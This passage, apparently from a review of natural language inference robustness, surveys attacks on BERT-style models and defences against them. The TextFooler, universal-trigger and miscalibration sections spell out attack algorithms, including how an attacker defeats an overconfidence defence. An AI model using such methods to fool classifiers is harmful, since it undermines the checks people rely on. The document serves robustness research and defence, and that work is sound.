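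MERGE never changes a label, so it cannot show whether a model detects an edit that should change the label. This is a reason to keep the older sets for testing subtle contradictions. About 20% of the SNLI seeds and 30% of the MultiNLI seeds are contradictions, but Zgreabăn and colleagues report results by dataset and word class, not by label. It is therefore still unknown whether models are less consistent on contradictions than on entailments.

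## Word-substitution attacks, and what training against them does to small changes of meaning

An adversarial attack searches for an edit that makes one particular model fail, whereas the test sets described so far use the same edited sentences for every model. The usual attack on NLI models replaces words with near-synonyms, which should leave the correct label unchanged, and it nearly always finds an edit that changes the model's answer. Training the model to keep its answer under such substitutions is the obvious remedy, but it is risky for a contradiction detector because the model may not distinguish a harmless synonym from a word that makes the sentence false.

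### How TextFooler finds a failure

TextFooler is a widely used attack of this kind. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can't look inside the model, but can submit texts and read the predicted label and the model's confidence. Starting from a pair that the model classifies correctly, the program takes these steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, it adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It then ranks the words by this score, leaving out function words such as "the" and "none".
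2. For the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 substitutes, using word representations designed to place synonyms close together.
3. It discards substitutes that belong to a different part of speech. It also discards those that change the sentence too much, according to a separate model that scores how similar two sentences are.
4. It submits the text with each remaining substitute. If any of them changes the prediction, the attack has succeeded, and the program keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original.
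5. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

On a sample of 1,000 SNLI test pairs, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. The texts averaged eight words, and the attack replaced 18.5% of the words, or one or two per text. It needed about 60 queries per text. On the matched part of MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6%. In one SNLI example, the premise describes boys in soccer uniforms and the hypothesis puts them in "band uniforms". Replacing "uniforms" with "garment" in the hypothesis changed BERT's answer.

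Much of the drop in accuracy comes from the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 59.2% of the pairs right. The 4.0% therefore measures accuracy under the worst edits a search can find, and is a poor guide to how BERT handles a typical paraphrase. This is consistent with the MERGE results, in which ordinary accuracy hardly changed when the edits were not aimed at a model's weak points.

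The similarity check in step 3, by contrast, has little effect on SNLI, where accuracy after the attack was 4.0% with the check and 3.6% without it. Jin and colleagues explain that the similarity model is not very sensitive to changes of meaning in such short sentences, which weakens the assumption that the edits preserve the label. When human judges labelled 100 of the SNLI examples, their labels for the edited and original versions agreed 85% of the time. One of the attack's known errors is replacing "kid" with "girl". If the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, "a kid is running" is an entailment, but "a girl is running" is neutral. The same swap would not change whether a film review is positive.

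Examples that fool one model often fool others. The older networks ESIM and InferSent correctly classified only 54.6% and 58.2% of the examples that fooled BERT, although both normally score around 85% on SNLI. The models may share some weaknesses, but the same pattern would appear if the word swaps had changed the correct label, because any good model should then change its answer.

Jin and colleagues also ran a small adversarial training experiment. They attacked BERT on SNLI's training set, added the successful examples to the data with their original labels, and retrained the model from scratch. A new attack then reduced its accuracy to 8.3%, compared with 4.0% before retraining, and had to replace slightly more words. The gain is small, and if some of the added examples resemble the "girl" example, the retrained model learns from them to ignore a difference in meaning.

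### How many of the attacks were real

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that such attacks succeed far less often than the published figures suggest. The usual attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an edit that changes the prediction. Their stricter rate counts an attack as successful only if it meets three conditions:

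- The model's prediction for the edited text differs from the original correct label.
- The correct label is the same after the edit as before it.
- A detector that looks for tampered text accepts the edited version as genuine.

The detector is a BERT model trained to distinguish ordinary MultiNLI examples from versions that TextFooler altered. A detector that rejected everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero, so Gupta and colleagues also report how often their detector rejects unaltered text, which is 6.6% of the time on MultiNLI.

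The study applied five attacks to 19 fine-tuned models. TextFooler's success rate against one of them, GPT2-XL, was 94.9% by the usual measure but only 6% by the stricter one. However, the detector's training examples came from TextFooler, which made this attack unusually easy to detect. On MultiNLI, the success rate fell least for DeepWordBug, which alters letters instead of whole words, but the drop was still 51.5 points.

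The fall to 6% reflects both attacks that changed the correct label and attacks that the detector blocked. Averaged over the models, the correct label changed in about 40% of cases for three of the five attacks, including TextFooler, and more often for an attack called BAE. Suppose TextFooler changes the model's answer on 95 of 100 pairs and the correct label changes in 40 of the 100. Between 55 and 60 valid attacks remain, so the detector must have blocked about 50 of them to leave 6. The detector is a sensible defence against a deliberate attacker, but it doesn't improve the NLI model itself. The valid attacks before detection are a better measure of the model, and on these rough figures they succeed on more than half of the pairs.

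The 40% is uncertain too. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide whether the label had changed, and estimated that GPT-4 was wrong 10–20% of the time. If it erred equally often on changed and unchanged labels, the true share would be about 33–38%. They also used only 100 MultiNLI pairs, so a measured success rate of 6% could easily reflect a true rate of 3% or 12%. Still, even the 15% disagreement among Jin's human judges would be a serious problem for a method that treats every change of answer as an error. On AGNews, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, the correct label changed less often, in 11–32% of cases. Word-substitution attacks are therefore a less reliable test for NLI than for some simpler tasks.

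### One word that fools a model on many sentences

TextFooler finds a new edit for each sentence, whereas a universal trigger is a word or short phrase that causes errors when added to many different sentences. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) searched for single trigger words to put in front of SNLI hypotheses. Their search needs access to a model's internals, so they ran it on ESIM and then tested the words on ELECTRA-small, a relative of BERT.

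The search begins by putting "the" in front of each hypothesis as the initial trigger word. It then calculates the gradient of the model's loss for a chosen wrong label, which indicates how small changes to the numbers representing the trigger word would make that label more or less likely. Next, it picks the vocabulary word that should lower the loss most. This is the word whose representation e′ minimises (e′ − e) · g, where e is the current word's representation and g is the gradient averaged over a batch of examples. The search repeats these steps several times because the gradient describes tiny changes, so it only approximates the effect of swapping one word for another.

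ELECTRA's accuracy on contradictions fell much less than its accuracy on the other labels:

| Correct label | Accuracy without an added word | Accuracy with a random word | Accuracy with a trigger | Share labelled contradiction with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% | 41.3% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% | 73.6% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

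The triggers that did the damage are familiar signs of contradiction, such as "nobody", which was added to entailed pairs, and "cats", which was added to neutral ones. Adding such a word to a true contradiction would only push the model towards the right answer, so this result does not show that the model is good at recognising contradictions. To attack contradictions, the search had to find signs of a different label, such as "joyously", which is associated with neutral pairs.

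Verma and Agarwal explain the smaller loss in a similar way. The five words most closely tied to contradiction occur 312 times in their data, compared with 128 times for neutral and 57 for entailment. Many contradictions therefore already contain a giveaway word, and one added word can't easily outweigh it. If this is right, the model withstands the attack because it relies on a shortcut. That shortcut doesn't help with a subtle contradiction, such as the hypothesis that dates a 1987 purchase to 1978, which contains no giveaway word like "nobody" or "cats". The experiment does not show how the model would handle such a case.

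The attack also harms contradiction detection more than one would expect from the 83.6% figure. If the three labels are equally common, 92% of ELECTRA's contradiction labels are correct without triggers but only 42% with them, because the model wrongly labels so many entailed and neutral pairs as contradictions. Some of these errors are debatable. One edited hypothesis reads "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside", and a careful reader might reasonably no longer call it an entailment.

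Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, half of them with triggers, brought accuracy on sentences with triggers back to between 87.5% and 92.0%. The model may have learned only to handle these particular words, as happened with "and false is not true" in the Stress Tests. It did slightly better with triggers than without them on all three labels. This could be chance, or the model may have learned which triggers tend to go with which label.

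### Fickle and obstinate errors

The attacks described so far test for oversensitivity, in which a model changes an answer that it should keep. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call this a fickle error. When a model keeps its answer after an edit that changes the correct label, they call it an obstinate error. They asked whether training a model to avoid fickle errors makes obstinate ones more common.

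In one of their examples, BERT makes both errors. The premise is "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts", and the hypothesis begins "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles". BERT correctly labels the original pair as entailment. Replacing "continued" with "incessant" changes its label to neutral, although the sentence is clumsy but means the same. Replacing "employers" with "employee" leaves the label at entailment, with 99.5% confidence, although the hypothesis is no longer about employers.

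The two errors may be linked because the distance between a model's representations of two texts doesn't match the difference in their meaning. A model represents each text as a list of numbers, and swapping in an odd synonym can change that list more than swapping in an antonym does. If training forces the model to give the same answer everywhere within a distance large enough to include the synonym, the model may also give that answer for the antonym.

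Chen and colleagues tested this with SAFER, a training method that randomly replaces words with close substitutes at every step. They trained BERT and RoBERTa this way on MultiNLI, then ran two attacks. The synonym attack resembles TextFooler and succeeds if it changes the model's answer. The antonym attack replaces one word in either sentence with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same. They left out neutral pairs, where an antonym might not change the label.

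| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
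| RoBERTa, balanced training | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER cut fickle errors by more than two thirds but increased obstinate errors by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. BERT's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the synonym attack would conclude that SAFER had improved it, even though the model had become worse at detecting reversed meanings.

The trade-off does not always appear, however. A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training, which generates synonym swaps aimed at the model's weak points. It reduced fickle errors by a third or more and left obstinate errors almost unchanged. On SNLI, SAFER raised BERT's obstinate error rate only from 69.9% to 72.1%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, they found no significant trade-off on MultiNLI but did find one on a dataset of question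 pairs.

The choice of substitutes may explain the difference. SAFER took its "synonyms" from the nearest neighbours in GloVe. These word representations, like those of the older models in Breaking NLI, place opposites and mutually exclusive words close together. Some of SAFER's substitutes therefore probably changed the label, and training would have taught the model to ignore those substitutions. A2T normally uses representations adjusted to keep antonyms apart. But the two methods also differ in how many words they change and how they choose them, so the experiment doesn't show whether bad synonyms caused the trade-off.

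The antonym figures are probably too high. Chen and colleagues assume that an antonym changes the label, though they acknowledge that sometimes it doesn't. If the premise is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the speaker is proposing outdoor activities. The attack also searches for swaps that don't change the model's answer, so it tends to find the ones that shouldn't change it. It's therefore hard to know how many of the 57.5% under ordinary training are real mistakes. The increase under SAFER is better evidence, since both versions of the model faced the same kind of attack.

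### Training on synonyms and antonyms together

Balanced Adversarial Training tries to reduce both kinds of error. For each training pair x, the program makes a version x_s with synonyms and a version x_a with an antonym. It then adds a contrastive loss to the ordinary one, which pulls the synonym version towards the original in the model's internal representation and pushes the antonym version away. The version that worked better on obstinate errors uses this total loss:

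L = L_ordinary + λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is a distance between 0 and 1, m is the margin by which the antonym version should be further away than the synonym version, and λ sets the weight of the contrastive part. Chen and colleagues set m to 1. Suppose a model places the synonym version at a distance of 0.3 and the antonym version at 0.1. The contrastive part is then 0.3 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.2. If training moves them to 0.1 and 0.8, it falls to 0.3. A second version penalises the two distances separately by adding α · d(x, x_s) for the synonym and β · max(0, m − d(x, x_a)) for the antonym. The weights α and β control how much each kind of error matters.

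On MultiNLI, the combined loss reduced the antonym attack's success from 57.5% to 34.3% for BERT and from 55.9% to 33.0% for RoBERTa, with no real loss of accuracy. The synonym attack also succeeded less often than under ordinary training, though still more than twice as often as under SAFER. This seems a good tradeoff for a detector of subtle contradictions, because a fickle error on an entailed sentence causes a false alarm, whereas an obstinate error can let a false statement pass as true.

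The detector may miss more contradictions than the drop to 34% suggests, for two reasons. First, the contrastive loss teaches the model that the antonym version is different, but not which label to give it. A model that moves from "entailment" to "neutral" avoids an obstinate error but still misses the contradiction. Second, the training and the attack both drew their antonyms from WordNet, so part of the gain may come from recognising familiar word pairs. Chen's experiments also tested only antonyms and negation, not altered dates, names or numbers, which are the most common small errors in real text.

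### Changing the numbers instead of the words

Searching for bad substitutes during training is slow, and as the "girl" example shows, the substitutes may have the wrong label. An alternative is to leave the words alone and slightly change the numbers that represent them inside the model, called embeddings. Training can then use gradients to find the most damaging change directly. FreeLB, a method from 2019, takes this approach. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, give its objective as:

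minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

In this formula, x is the text's embeddings, y the correct label, θ the model's parameters, f its prediction and L the loss. The inner step finds the small change δ that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce the loss despite that change. FreeLB saves time by using the same gradient calculation for both steps.

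Their own method, ALUM, keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for inconsistency:

minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x; θ), y) + α · max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) ]

The added term compares the model's predictions before and after the change, so it doesn't need a correct label. ALUM can therefore be used in pretraining, where a model learns to fill in hidden words and several words may be equally acceptable. The term's weight α was 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning.

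ALUM improved results on new text. BERT's accuracy on the mismatched part of MultiNLI rose from 84.4% to 86.1%, while longer pretraining without the penalty raised it only to 84.8%. On Adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool models, large RoBERTa rose from 49.7% to 57.0%. Liu and colleagues describe this as greater robustness, which is true in the sense that the models handle hard examples better, but the results don't show that they resist word swaps or detect small changes of meaning.

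The evidence that embedding-space training protects against word swaps is weak. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared the approaches on film reviews, using BERT and two simple methods that represent the FreeLB and ALUM types of objective. The FreeLB type had the best ordinary accuracy on short reviews, 86.6% compared with 85.3% for normal training. But TextFooler succeeded against it 87.8% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the normal model. Training on A2T's actual word swaps reduced TextFooler's success to 77.9% but lowered accuracy by nearly 2 points. Altinisik's team suggest that some of these swaps change the meaning while keeping the old label, which would make the training data noisier.

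These embedding changes are usually much smaller than the distance between two real words. Training against them smooths the model's behaviour around each sentence, which seems to help with new text but may not make the model robust to even the nearest synonym. It might therefore also do less than SAFER to make a model ignore antonyms. None of these experiments tests that, however, and the ALUM penalty does reward the model for keeping its answer, whether or not the answer should change.

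### Robustness that is only overconfidence

A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack's search missed examples that would fool the model. TextFooler deletes or replaces words and uses the drop in the model's confidence to guide its search. If the model's confidence is nearly 100% for every text, the attack gets almost no information about which words matter.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this without retraining the model at all. A classifier gives each label c a raw score s_c, and converts the scores into probabilities by this formula:

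P(c) = exp(s_c / T) / Σ exp(s_i / T)

The temperature T is normally 1. A low value makes the model extremely confident but doesn't change which label scores highest. When the researchers lowered the temperature of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on a set of film reviews, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, even though it still gave the same answer to any given text.

The attacker undoes the effect by adjusting the temperature of a copy of the model until its confidence roughly matches how often it is right, then searching for adversarial examples on the copy and submitting them to the original. DeBERTa's accuracy fell back to 17.8% under this attack.

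One form of adversarial training accidentally made the model overconfident because it included a step that rescales gradients. Accuracy under TextFooler appeared to be 56.5%, but fell to 18.4% after recalibration. FreeLB, trained without the rescaling, reached only 19.5%, barely better than the ordinary model. Training at a very high temperature gave a real but modest improvement, from 18.8% to 26.8% after recalibration, and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1 point.

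Raina and colleagues demonstrated the illusion on sentiment, emotion and news classification, not on NLI pairs. But attacks on NLI models use the same confidence scores, so there is no obvious reason NLI would be exempt. Reported gains such as SAFER's are worth checking on a recalibrated copy of the model before anyone relies on them.

### Guarantees against every combination of swaps

A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a search. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) fix a list of allowed substitutes for each word. A typical film review in their data has about 10³¹ combinations, far too many to try, so they calculate a range that must contain every result. If one number in a word's embedding is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.6 depending on the substitute, its range is 0.2 to 0.6. A layer that multiplies the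 number by −2 and adds 1 changes the range to −0.2 to 0.6. The calculation continues layer by layer to the output. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, no combination of allowed substitutes can change the answer.

The ranges can be too wide, because they include combinations of numbers that match no real word. In certified training, Jia and colleagues therefore train the model to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the worst-case loss. On SNLI, with swaps in the hypothesis only, accuracy on adversarially chosen swaps was 41% after normal training, 71% after adding examples with substitutes to the training data, and 75% after certified training. On film reviews, which are longer than SNLI's sentences and allow many more combinations of swaps, the figures were 8%, 35% and 75%. The SNLI models were much smaller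 and simpler than BERT.

Work on such guarantees continues. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit both how fast a model's output can change and how fast that rate of change can itself vary. If δ is the change in the input, their bound on one output F is:

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

The training penalises two quantities. M_j is the largest possible effect of a small change in input number j, and T_jk is the largest possible curvature, which captures how changes in input numbers j and k reinforce each other. On a set of questions sorted by topic, one network was attacked by a search for combinations of word swaps, and it still got 90.7% of the questions it had previously answered correctly right. Its accuracy on unaltered questions was 63.3%, compared with 72.6% after standard training, so it got about 57% of all questions right under attack. The experiments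 used two older types of network and did not include NLI.

For subtle contradictions, the main limitation of certified training is the list of substitutes. A certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same for every word on the list, even if a substitute changes the correct answer. Suppose that a premise and its hypothesis both say that the instrument in the case is a viola, and that the list for "viola" includes "cello". If the answer "entailment" is certified, the model will still give that answer when "viola" is changed to "cello" in the hypothesis, and so miss the contradiction.

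## Adversarial NLI: people writing examples against a model in rounds

Word-swapping attacks can only make the edits on their lists, and they often change the correct label by accident. A person trying to fool a model can write any sentence, and other people can check the label before the model's answer counts as an error. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected examples this way over three rounds, with a newly trained model in each. Their dataset, ANLI, serves as both a hard test and training data.

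### How a round works

1. A crowd worker, the writer, sees a short passage (the premise) and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit that label.
2. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees how probable it considers each label.
3. If the model gives the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If it gives another label, the writer explains why they think it went wrong.
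4. Two other workers label each pair that fooled the model. If both agree with the writer, it counts as a verified error. If only one does, a third worker breaks the tie. If the two agree with each other against the writer, their label replaces the writer's, and the pair can only become training data.
5. The researchers train a new model on the examples collected so far together with older datasets, and the next round begins with new passages.

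The development and test sets of Adversarial NLI contain only verified model errors, while the training set also includes attempts that failed to fool the model. Verified errors make up 9.5% of the roughly 169,000 examples, or about 16,000, and 6,400 of those are in the development and test sets. That leaves about 10,000 verified errors among the 162,865 training examples, or 6%. Most of the other training examples are failed attempts, and nobody checked their labels.

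| Round | Model to fool | Source of premises | Training examples | Apparent errors | Verified errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on the same data plus FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with round 2 added | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts of speech, how-to guides | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% |

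In rounds 2 and 3, each attempt faced one of several RoBERTa models, picked at random, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of any one model. Writers needed 6.4 tries on average to fool the model, compared with 3.4 in round 1. Much of this difference may come from RoBERTa being a better model than BERT. The Wikipedia passages in rounds 2 and 3 give a fairer comparison, because both rounds targeted RoBERTa. The verified error rate on those passages fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, a modest gain from 45,000 more training examples.

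About 62% of apparent errors in round 1 passed verification, but only about 49% did in the later rounds. When a model is harder to fool, a larger share of its apparent errors are mistakes by the writer or pairs with a disputable label. Anyone who repeats this with a much stronger model will probably have to discard even more of them.

Many of the verified contradictions are subtle. One premise describes the German industrialist Eduard Schulte as "one of the first" to warn the Allies of the Holocaust, and the hypothesis calls him "the only person" to do so. BERT classified the pair as "neutral". The writer explained that, according to the context, Schulte was not the only one, and both verifiers agreed.

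A contradiction from round 3 is more debatable. In the premise, Greg gave "all the information he felt comfortable sharing" in a survey, and in the hypothesis, he gave "some of" it. RoBERTa answered "entailment", and the writer thought the model could not distinguish "some" from "all". But someone who gave all of it also gave some of it, so the pair is a contradiction only if "some" implies "not all".

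### What training on the data changed

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy as Nie and colleagues added data. Guessing would get 33% on each round.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| Plus FEVER and round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| Plus round 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 92.9% | 91.0% |
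| Plus round 3 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |

Training on a round helps a lot with that round's test set but only a little with the next one. This is partly inevitable for RoBERTa, because writers chose the round 2 and 3 examples because they fooled it. BERT was not the target in those rounds, so its results are a better guide. Adding round 1 to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on round 2 only from 28.9% to 32.6%, and adding round 2 raised its accuracy on round 3 from 29.3% to 33.4%. The models mostly learned to handle the kinds of examples writers had already found.

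Training on ANLI examples helps even when the total amount of data stays the same. When the researchers replaced part of SNLI and MultiNLI with the same number of ANLI examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on round 1 development examples rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs changed by half a point or less. Training on ANLI alone lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs to 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on MultiNLI, so it makes sense to keep the older data.

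Perturbing the embeddings with ALUM adds another 3.3 points, raising RoBERTa's score on the whole test set from 53.7% to 57.0%. The gain looks like 7.3 points in Liu and colleagues' paper because the 49.7% they give for RoBERTa without ALUM covers only examples by writers whose work was kept out of the training data.

ANLI also has shortcuts. A RoBERTa model trained on all the datasets but shown only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Adding the premise raised the score by less than 3 points in rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets are too difficult for the model. They reject the idea that the training data is bad, because a model trained on ANLI alone does well on MultiNLI. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how a model can beat guessing by 10 to 16 points without seeing the premise.

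The familiar shortcuts are not responsible, because a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI got no more than 33.1% on any round. Writers may have created new cues by reversing the old ones. If a model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, a writer can easily fool it with an entailment that contains "not". In one round 1 example, the premise is that a hospital will integrate care, education and research, and the hypothesis is that it has "still not integrated" them. The correct label is entailment, but BERT predicted contradiction. A model trained on many such pairs could learn the reversed cue without learning to handle negation.

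### The Stress Tests and contradictions alone

Nie and colleagues report that training on ANLI improves results on four of the Stress Tests: antonyms, numbers, negation and word overlap. A comparison of RoBERTa models trained with and without ANLI supports this only for antonyms and numbers.

| Stress Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Numbers | 62.1% | 80.6% |
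| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Length | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Spelling | 86.2% | 86.3% |

The antonym test contains only contradictions, so the 4-point gain on it is the paper's most direct evidence about detecting subtle ones. The 18-point gain on the number test is plausible, since the first two rounds of ANLI contain many dates and ages. However, the researchers tuned both models on each test's development set beforehand, and simple rules that ignore the numbers' values solve most of the number test, so some of that gain may come from learning those rules better.

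The ANLI paper gives no separate accuracy for contradictions. *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) reports it for two language models prompted with three worked examples instead of fine-tuned. On 585 ANLI contradictions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was right 63.9% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 63.3%. When gpt-oss-120b first wrote down a relevant piece of common knowledge, its accuracy on contradictions rose to 76.0%, but its accuracy on neutral pairs fell from 76.1% to 43.0%. The extra step seems to have made the model less likely to answer "neutral", whether or not that was correct.

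One of the contradictions that the added knowledge helped with has a doubtful label. In the premise, the physician Maurice Généreux was convicted of assisting a suicide in 1998, and Jack Kevorkian in 1999. The hypothesis is that Kevorkian's actions influenced Généreux. This is labeled a contradiction on the grounds that later actions can't influence earlier ones, but the actions may have happened in a different order from the convictions. The answer without the added knowledge was "neutral", which seems better.

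### Numbers, names and knowledge

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert tag all 3,200 development examples to find out which kinds of inference fooled the models, which took several hundred hours. The scheme has 40 tags under a few broad headings, and the expert used a tag only if a reader would need that inference to reach the label. A second expert tagged 200 of the examples, and the two agreed on 92% of decisions about the broad headings and 75% of those about the finer tags.

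Their counts by label can be used to calculate what the contradictions depend on. The columns add up to more than 100% because an example can have several tags.

| Share of contradictions that depend on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 56% | 47% | 26% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and comparison | 25% | 35% | 52% |
| Reference: names, pronouns and family relations | 23% | 31% | 26% |
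| "Tricky" language, such as changed word order and implied meaning | 41% | 41% | 38% |
| Reasoning with outside knowledge | 36% | 47% | 45% |

Numbers were also the most common source of contradiction in the sample that de Marneffe and colleagues gathered from real text, so the first two rounds are more relevant to subtle contradictions than SNLI is. Much of the drop in round 3 is probably due to the new genres introduced in that round, since numbers matter in 39.7% of Wikipedia examples but only 17.2% of news examples and 3.5% of fiction examples. Numbers may also have become a poor way to fool the model.

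Williams and colleagues measured difficulty by the average probability a model assigned to the correct label. For the RoBERTa model that writers faced in round 3, the average was 0.52 for numbers, 0.44 or 0.45 for basic, tricky and reasoning examples, and 0.41 for reference. They conclude that reference was the hardest category for the models overall. Reference includes working out which person a pronoun or nickname stands for. A detector has to do this before it can detect that a summary credits the wrong person.

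Numerical examples look easier than they are because most come from rounds 1 and 2, and this model had trained on data from both. On round 3 alone, they had the lowest figure of these five categories, 0.20. This shows that writers could still find numerical errors after two rounds of training, although low figures are unsurprising on examples chosen to fool such a model. Within the reasoning category, the model did best when the hypothesis described something likely, worse when it needed a particular fact, and worst on statements of opinion.

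A few labels are out of date. A premise from round 2 describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is that it "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". That was an entailment in 2019 but is false in 2026, so a model that takes the current date into account is marked wrong for the right answer. The expert also disagreed with the original label for 2–3% of examples and considered about 3% ambiguous.

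More recent evidence also suggests that ANLI depends on small details. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) converted premises and hypotheses into lists of simple facts, for example that a girl is young. They added related facts from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, and trained a small language model on the result. The conversion blurs dates and comparisons, so "since 1953" and "in 1953" become identical. The model was less accurate than the same model trained on the full text, by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 9 to 14 points on ANLI. The conversion also makes more mistakes on ANLI's long premises, so lost detail doesn't explain the whole drop.

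### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds may be too few to judge the method. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran twenty, and kept the work manageable by using only ten premises, all paragraphs from books in Project Gutenberg. They collected hypotheses in three ways at once, with separate workers for each:

- With no model, workers simply wrote hypotheses.
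- With a static model, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed.
- With a dynamic model, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round.

Each method produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total, and about 7,000 of these passed a check by other workers. The only labels were "entailed" and "not entailed". This avoids disputes over whether an example is neutral or a contradiction, but the results don't measure how well the models detect contradictions in particular.

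For the test set, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages without trying to fool any model. After 21 unclear hypotheses were removed based on crowd workers' answers, human accuracy on the rest was 93.2%. The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate after each of the first four rounds, but by round 20 the model trained on dynamic data was best, with an error rate of 15.6%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an error rate of about 21% for that model. The model trained on static data fell between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant.

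The dynamic method produced longer and more varied hypotheses with fewer obvious shortcuts. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 69.7% on the dynamic examples and 75.4% on the ordinary ones, though part of that gap is probably due to the ordinary set's less balanced labels. Workers found the retrained model harder to fool as the rounds went on, but they fooled the static model about as often at the end as at the beginning. Dynamic examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues consider them better value because the benefit of ordinary data soon levelled off.

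The benefit did not extend beyond the ten passages. After twenty rounds, all three final models did about as well on HANS and MultiNLI as the RoBERTa model they started from. This matters because a contradiction detector regularly has to handle new texts. Collecting such data on many more passages might produce broader gains, as Wallace and colleagues hope, but their experiment doesn't test this.

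### Data shaped by the model it was meant to fool

Writers who try to fool a model avoid whatever it does well, so the model's strengths and weaknesses shape the data. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) measured the consequences for a task in which a model finds the answer to a question in a short passage. They randomly assigned workers to write ordinary questions, questions meant to fool BERT, or questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA. All the workers saw the same passages and got the same basic pay, but those trying to fool a model also got a bonus for each success.

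The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions. On adversarial test sets from earlier work, RoBERTa did 6 to 9 points better after training on questions that had fooled BERT. But on nine of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly worse after training on adversarial questions than on ordinary ones, and on six the gap was more than 10 points. On biomedical questions, it gave exactly the right answer 23.5% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 35.1% after training on ordinary questions.

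The questions suggest a reason. In the development sets, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them. Similarly, if an NLI model reliably catches altered dates, writers could stop altering them, and a new model trained only on their later examples would learn from few such contradictions.

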